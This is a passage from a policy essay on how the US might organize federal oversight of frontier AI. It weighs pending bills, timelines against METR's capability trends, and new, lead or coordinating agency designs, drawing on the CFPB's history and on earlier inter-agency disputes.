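Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by July 2027, which would be fast, most of its rules would not take effect until January 2029 because of its 18-month delay. The delay is reasonable for an agency that has to hire evaluators and write standards. Order 14409, by comparison, was only six months old in December 2026.

AI may change a great deal in that time. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the length of the tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate it would grow about sixfold in 18 months, though nobody knows whether the trend will last.

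Some forecasters expect even larger changes. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI overtaking the best human AI researchers in 2027. If the scenario is right, this could happen before any of the three bills takes full effect. Even if it happens three years later, in 2030, it could still come before the end of a typical dispute, since one that starts in June 2026 and lasts seven years would end in mid-2033.

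The interim arrangement therefore matters more for AI than it did for futures or broadband. So do powers that take effect immediately, such as the SAFE AI Act's emergency orders. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Rules that officials can adjust would help too, but the FRONTIER Act's summary from the Office of Representative Trahan mentions letting the regulator raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that decide which developers the law covers. If dangerous models became cheaper to build, a small developer might escape the rules until Congress lowered the thresholds.

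### A new agency, a lead agency or a coordinator

A new agency could hire specialists and be responsible for the whole problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a useful test of this idea because Congress created it to bring together work that had been split among several agencies, much as AI oversight is now.

Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a single agency for consumer financial protection in 2007. Seven federal agencies shared that responsibility at the time, and most had other priorities. The Obama administration sent Congress a plan in June 2009, during the financial crisis, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) 13 months later as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The CFPB opened in July 2011, but Republican senators refused to confirm any director unless Congress weakened the job, and the Senate did not confirm one until July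 2013.

By its own count, the CFPB went on to win more than $21 billion in refunds, canceled debts and other relief for consumers. But putting the work in one agency made it easier to stop. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the director at will. In February 2025 the Trump administration told staff to stop nearly all their work, and in April it tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, but a judge blocked the dismissals. That summer, Congress cut the cap on the bureau's funding by almost half. State attorneys general could still enforce much of the same law because Dodd-Frank had left them that power.

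The CFPB's history suggests that Congress can create an agency quickly after a disaster, when one party controls both houses and the presidency. No party will control all three in 2027. A new AI agency would probably need at least two years to become effective, and a hostile president could then disable it. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, a common complaint about the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Bullock doubts that an FDA-style licensing system would suit frontier AI.

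Making Commerce the lead agency would be faster, since it already houses CAISI. But Commerce also promotes American business. The Atomic Energy Commission also promoted the industry it regulated, nuclear power, until Congress split it up. The separate safety regulator opened in 1975, 14 years after the fatal reactor accident in Idaho. A lead agency can also keep other agencies from acting. Anthropic's leaked draft would in effect have made Commerce the only agency able to stop a model, so no other could have stepped in if Commerce made a mistake.

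The remaining option is to keep the existing regulators and have someone at the White House coordinate them. This would work well for medical software and cars, but a coordinator cannot make a developer hand over a frontier model if none of the agencies can.

The strongest practical design combines the last two options. Commerce would test frontier models under a statute, other agencies would keep authority over the products they already regulate, and states could enforce the federal rules, as they do for nutrition labels. This design is also closest to what Congress is already considering.

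### Can analogies forecast anything?

With 17 disputes to choose from, a forecaster can find a precedent for almost any prediction, such as cultured meat for a quick settlement or remote prescribing for deadlock. It is possible to test how serious this problem is because some of the same agencies fought more than once, and their previous dispute would have been an obvious analogy for the next.

| New dispute | Obvious precedent | Length of precedent | Actual length |
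|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | Stock-index futures | 7y 2m | 2y 7m |
| Crypto | Swaps | 2y 7m | 9y 4m so far |
| Cultured meat | Engineered organisms | 1y 6m | 9m |
| Engineered livestock | Cultured meat | 9m | 6y so far |

Predictions of a dispute's length based on the best available analogy were off by at least a factor of two every time, some too long and others too short. Predictions of how the dispute would end were more accurate. Congress settled the dispute over swaps by statute, as it had for futures, and the agencies divided oversight of cultured meat without a new law, as they had for engineered crops. The livestock agreement was an exception because one agency refused to give up its work.

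The dates in the AI forecasts rest mainly on the whole set of disputes, while the precedents mostly inform the kind of settlement and the gap. The objection still has some force for those two. Computer security looks like the closest match for AI testing because the same two agencies are involved, but one could argue that the Ligado dispute is closer because it also set a commercial technology against military concerns. That dispute has been open for seven years, so accepting the comparison would lower the chance of a testing statute by 2030, but a shortage of evaluators would still be the most likely gap.

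Stating in advance what would count as failure also makes the forecasts harder to reinterpret later. A forecast with a 55% chance can easily be reasonable and still turn out wrong, so one failure would be weak evidence against the method. If all three forecasts failed, and AI disputes ended in ways that none of the older ones did, the most likely mistake would be the analogy between them.
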